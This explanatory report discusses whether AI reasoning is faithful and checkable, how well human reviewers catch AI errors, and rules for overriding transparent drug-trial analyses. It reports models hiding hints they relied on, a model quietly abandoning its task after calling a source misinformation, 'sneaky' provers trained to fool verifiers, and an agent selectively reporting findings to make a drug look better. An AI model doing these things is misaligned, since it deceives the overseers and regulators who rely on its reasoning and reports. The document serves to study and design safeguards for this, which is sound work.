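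### Whether stated reasoning shows what drove the answer

Many language models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text faithfully reported what drove the answer, the analysis would be partly transparent, and reviewers could read it like a colleague's notes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that people trust models too readily because the text merely looks faithful.

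Researchers usually test this by adding a hint that suggests an answer to a question, seeing whether the model's answer changes, and checking whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time.

Models from the same period did much better on questions without planted hints. Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models argued plausibly for "yes" to both questions, or "no" to both. The rate of these contradictions reached 13% in one model but was 0.04% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it reasoned before answering. The test detects only contradictions, so it would miss a model whose account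 of its reasons was consistent but wrong.

Even when the steps are sound, a reader may not be able to tell which ones mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stopped small models after each step of a mathematics solution and had them finish it 50 times from there. They counted a step as important if it changed how often the model reached its original answer. In one solution, the model wondered in two similar sentences whether it had made a mistake; one had no effect, while the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps from the text, did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible.

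Du and colleagues also found that larger models did better mainly because the right answer was already likely before the first step. The share of such solutions rose from 25% in the smallest model to 39% in the largest. If this holds for much bigger models, their written reasoning will explain less about how they solve problems that are easy for them. On hard competition problems, nearly every solution still had at least one step that mattered.

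Reasoning can also sound responsible while leading the model away from its task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes tests in which models were supposed to stay faithful to a source. On one group of sources, a Claude Sonnet model argued in 65% of its reasoning that the source was misinformation, and then departed from it. A reader would have needed the original instruction to notice that the model had changed the task. In a drug trial, the equivalent would be a careful argument for excluding some patients who should be included under the trial plan.

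OpenAI's researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent (Pachocki and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. No leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), so a regulator can't easily look up how faithful a particular model's reasoning is.

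But reviewers can test an explanation by changing the supposed cause and seeing what happens. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The investigating AI proposed that the names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", were causing the error. When it renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help another AI predict the effects of such changes. For now, experimenting on an opaque model's inputs seems to be a better way to test explanations than trying to look inside it.

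### Training models to give answers people can check

Developers can also train models to produce solutions that are easier to check. The best-known early attempt is *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, which Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI published in July 2024. They had a large "prover" model write solutions to school mathematics problems and a much smaller "verifier" model judge whether each one was correct.

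The prover earned a reward for convincing the verifier, in some runs with correct solutions (the helpful role) and in others with wrong ones (the sneaky role). After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on the new solutions, including those that had fooled it. Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became easier for people to judge correctly in a short time.

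Training for solutions that were both correct and checkable achieved only about half of the accuracy improvement that came from training for correctness alone, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax. However, training for correctness alone made the solutions harder for people to check. As the training for checkability went on, people became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so this technique can also produce more convincing mistakes.

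These were simple problems with known answers, and the models are far out of date. Later work suggests the tax may not be inevitable. According to its full title, *CRoS* (2026) presents a training method that improves both accuracy and the faithfulness of the reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded reasoning that was informative about the model's own output, which required no correct answers or verifier. This made the reasoning more useful to monitors in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made hard to monitor.

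Faithful reasoning and checkable reasoning are different goals. A model could truthfully report that it relied on a subtle pattern in 10,000 patients, even if nobody could check whether the pattern was real. It could also reach a conclusion by unknown means and then point out a coding error that anyone can confirm. A regulator deciding between two analyses mostly needs reasoning that can be checked.

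### When people can overrule the AI

Many rules for AI rely on a person who can reject its output, and the public likes this safeguard. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops at Geneva University Hospitals in which 84% of a small panel of staff, patients and students considered human review of automated decisions critical, a higher share than for any other measure. This support doesn't show whether human review improves the decisions.

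A reviewer helps only if the AI mistakes that the reviewer corrects outnumber the correct answers that the reviewer spoils. For yes-or-no questions, let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review improves accuracy only if:

c(1 − a) > w × a

A reviewer who catches 60% of an AI's errors and wrongly overturns 5% of its correct answers would raise a weaker AI's accuracy from 85% to about 90%. The same reviewer would lower a stronger AI's accuracy from 99% to about 95%. To improve on the stronger AI, the reviewer would have to overturn fewer than 0.6% of its correct answers.

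Experiments fit this pattern. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments that measured how people and AI performed alone and together. On average, the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together improved on both when people alone were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was more accurate. People who are good at a task may be better at telling when to trust the AI.

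People can fail by rejecting good advice. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite more recent studies in which ignoring correct advice was the more common failure.

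Automation bias is the opposite failure, in which people accept an automated answer they would have recognised as wrong on their own, or miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who read mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggested rating was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

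Showing people an explanation may not prevent this. Also in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 US clinicians on written cases of sudden breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without help. Advice from a reasonably good model raised this by 3 percentage points, but advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11. Adding images that highlighted what the biased model had relied on reduced the loss only from 11 points to 9, and chance could explain that improvement. Bjelogrlic and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that explanations help when they make checking an answer easier than accepting it blindly.

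Reviewers may also lose their skill. A study of Polish clinics published in 2025 found that doctors performing colonoscopies without AI detected precancerous growths in 28% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22% afterwards. Because the researchers did not assign clinics at random, other changes may have contributed.

Drug regulators face a harder version of these problems. If an AI analysis is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who handles 20 trials a year will see one error every five years on average. Because nobody observes a drug's true effect, the reviewer will probably never learn which analysis was wrong, and so will have little chance to get better at spotting errors. A general right to overrule a very accurate AI is therefore a weak safeguard, and reviewers are much better placed to catch an error when they have a specific claim to check.

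### When the AI finds the reason for the gap

Stronger AI could make the choice between opaque and transparent analyses less important by finding out why they disagree. If it identifies a data fault or a missing covariate, a statistician can correct the transparent analysis and rerun it. The decision then rests on an analysis that people can follow, even though the opaque one led to the correction.

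In the blood-pressure trial, the planned regression estimated a benefit of 2 millimetres, with an interval from a harm of 1 to a benefit of 5, and the network-adjusted analysis estimated a benefit of 3. Suppose an AI agent investigates and reports that the regression left out kidney disease. At the start of the trial, 60 of the 200 patients on the drug had kidney disease, compared with 40 of the 200 on placebo. Patients with kidney disease finished with blood pressure about 10 millimetres higher than similar patients without it, whichever treatment they received. The difference of 10 percentage points in kidney disease raised the drug group's average by about 1 millimetre (0.1 × 10) relative to the placebo group's, which hid part of the benefit.

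A reviewer can check this account without understanding the network:

1. Clinic records show whether doctors diagnosed the disease before treatment was assigned. If some diagnoses came later, the drug could have influenced them.

2. Older trials show whether kidney disease really predicts higher pressure in patients of the same age, weight and starting pressure.

3. The reviewer can give the frozen network the same kidney status for every patient and repeat the adjustment. If the estimate falls from 3 to about 2, kidney disease does account for the gap. If it stays near 3, the agent has found something true that isn't the reason for the disagreement.

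4. The statistician adds kidney disease to the regression. With these figures, the benefit becomes 3 millimetres, with an interval from about 0.1 to 5.9.

The rerun is transparent and supports a claim of benefit, but it is still post hoc. An imbalance at least this large arises by chance in about one baseline characteristic in 50. An agent that searched 50 unrelated characteristics would find one on average, and about half of such imbalances would make the drug look worse than it is. If the agent reports only those, it can make a useless drug look better without saying anything false. The sponsor also would have had no reason to search if the first result had not been disappointing. Under FDA's 1998 guideline, neither result automatically takes precedence, as with any important imbalance that the plan ignored.

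A data fault is often a better reason for a correction, because someone can confirm it outside the trial's results. If the agent reports that one clinic's pressure monitor read 8 millimetres too high in March, the clinic can check the repair record. But even accurate corrections can bias the result if the sponsor chooses which ones to make. Suppose faulty monitors understated the benefit at five clinics and overstated it at five others. A sponsor that corrected only the first five would overstate the benefit. To prevent this, the agent has to search every clinic in the same way, and the sponsor has to report everything the agent finds.

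Stronger AI makes such searches take almost no effort. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica Hullman describes asking Claude Code to reproduce one of her studies and vary the main choices in the analysis. It did so far faster than she could have, but then summarised the variations by counting how many gave significant results. That count has no clear meaning, because the variations are not a random sample of anything. A sponsor could present a hundred legible reruns in the same way, and a regulator might mistake them for a hundred pieces of evidence.

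It is better to run the search before unblinding. An agent could still discover from the pooled data that kidney disease strongly predicts blood pressure, or that a clinic's readings jumped in March. The sponsor could then amend the plan to make the regression that includes kidney disease the primary analysis. Used this way, AI improves the transparent method, so nothing has to override it.

### Requiring an explanation before an override

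Some disagreements will appear only after unblinding. One proposal is to let the transparent result stand in these cases until someone has explained the AI's disagreement in a way that others can check. The explanation would have to name a specific cause, predict what will happen when an analyst corrects or removes that cause, and rest on evidence other than the AI's own account. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with themselves, describes a similar way to test a model's reasoning, by changing the factors the model called decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

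The rule will block some correct disagreements because they go unexplained, but it will also stop some wrong ones. The table compares the rule with always following the AI over 10,000 cases. It assumes that the transparent method is right 85% of the time, that errors are independent, that checkable explanations exist for 60% of the disagreements in which the AI is right, and that a false explanation passes the check in 10% of those in which it is wrong.

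| Accuracy of the AI | Correct disagreements that the rule rejects | Wrong disagreements that the rule stops |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 540 | 765 |
| 95% | 570 | 383 |
| 99% | 594 | 77 |

With these invented rates, the rule is worth having if the AI is only somewhat better than the transparent method, but becomes hard to justify as the AI approaches perfection. It could still be justified for drug approval when few candidates work. Among 10,000 speculative drugs, one in ten of them effective, a 99% accurate AI would favour 225 that the transparent method rejected. The rule would block 59 effective drugs and 69 ineffective ones.

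Rising capability changes the other two rates as well. A stronger AI may find checkable explanations for more of its correct disagreements, so the rule would reject fewer of them. Its false explanations may also pass more often, as the sneaky provers' did, which would make the rule less useful. If the AI were 99% accurate and could explain 95% of its correct disagreements, the rule would reject only 74 of them and roughly break even. Nobody has measured either rate for analyses of drug trials, and the choice of default depends more on these rates than on general capability.

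The check also depends on who carries it out. Keswani and colleagues note that experts often misunderstand AI explanations, and that fewer than 1% of explanation methods have been tested on people. Having a second team run the predicted correction is safer than asking a committee whether the explanation sounds convincing.

#### When delay is costly

Waiting for an explanation does harm if the AI is right. Let H be the harm from wrongly following the AI, and h the harm from each day of wrongly keeping to the transparent result. If the AI is right with probability P, waiting D days costs P × h × D on average and can save at most (1 − P) × H. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if:

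D < (1 − P)H / (P × h)

Suppose a wrong override does as much harm as 190 days of wrongly sticking with the transparent result. If the AI has a 95% chance of being right, it's worth waiting at most 10 days for an explanation. If the chance is 66%, as for the speculative drugs, the limit rises to 98 days.

Forecasters had no time for this with Hurricane Isaias, which was a day or two from landfall. A strict version of the rule would have required them to use the less accurate physics-based models. They relied instead on the track record of DeepMind's model, and they were right to, because a record like that can substitute for an explanation.

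Drug regulators seldom have such a record, but they usually have more time. Reviewing an application takes months, and an agent might investigate a disagreement in hours, so a deadline of several weeks would add little delay. In an emergency, a regulator could allow limited access while the investigation continued, as long as it could withdraw the drug if the explanation failed. The aducanumab case shows that such conditions offer little protection unless the regulator enforces them.

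#### When no short explanation exists

Sometimes the AI may be right for reasons that nobody can state briefly. The network's estimate in the blood-pressure trial might depend on hundreds of weak patterns involving age, weight and blood chemistry, with no single pattern making much difference. A rule requiring a short explanation would reject this estimate however accurate the network was. It would also reward an AI for inventing a simple explanation, such as a single missing covariate, when the real reasons were complicated.

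Lean can check a mathematical proof too long for anyone to read. Trial analyses have no equivalent, but reviewers can sometimes test the disputed output. In WAYFIND, the software's reading of scarring differed from the pathologists' in at least 11 patients. A new panel could read the disputed slides, mixed with slides on which the software and pathologists had agreed, without knowing the treatment or either earlier reading. If the panel mostly agreed with the software's readings, regulators would have a reason to doubt the pathologists' readings, even if nobody could explain how the software produced its own. The panel would have to read the disputed slides from both trial groups, because rereading only those that might help the drug would bias the result.

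A network's estimate of an average benefit can't be broken up like this, because no single patient's record shows whether it is right. Under the explanation rule, the transparent analysis therefore stands, and the sponsor can only run a new trial with the network specified in its plan. That delay may be acceptable for another blood-pressure drug, but when patients have a fatal disease and no treatment, more of them could die because of the delay than the rule saves.
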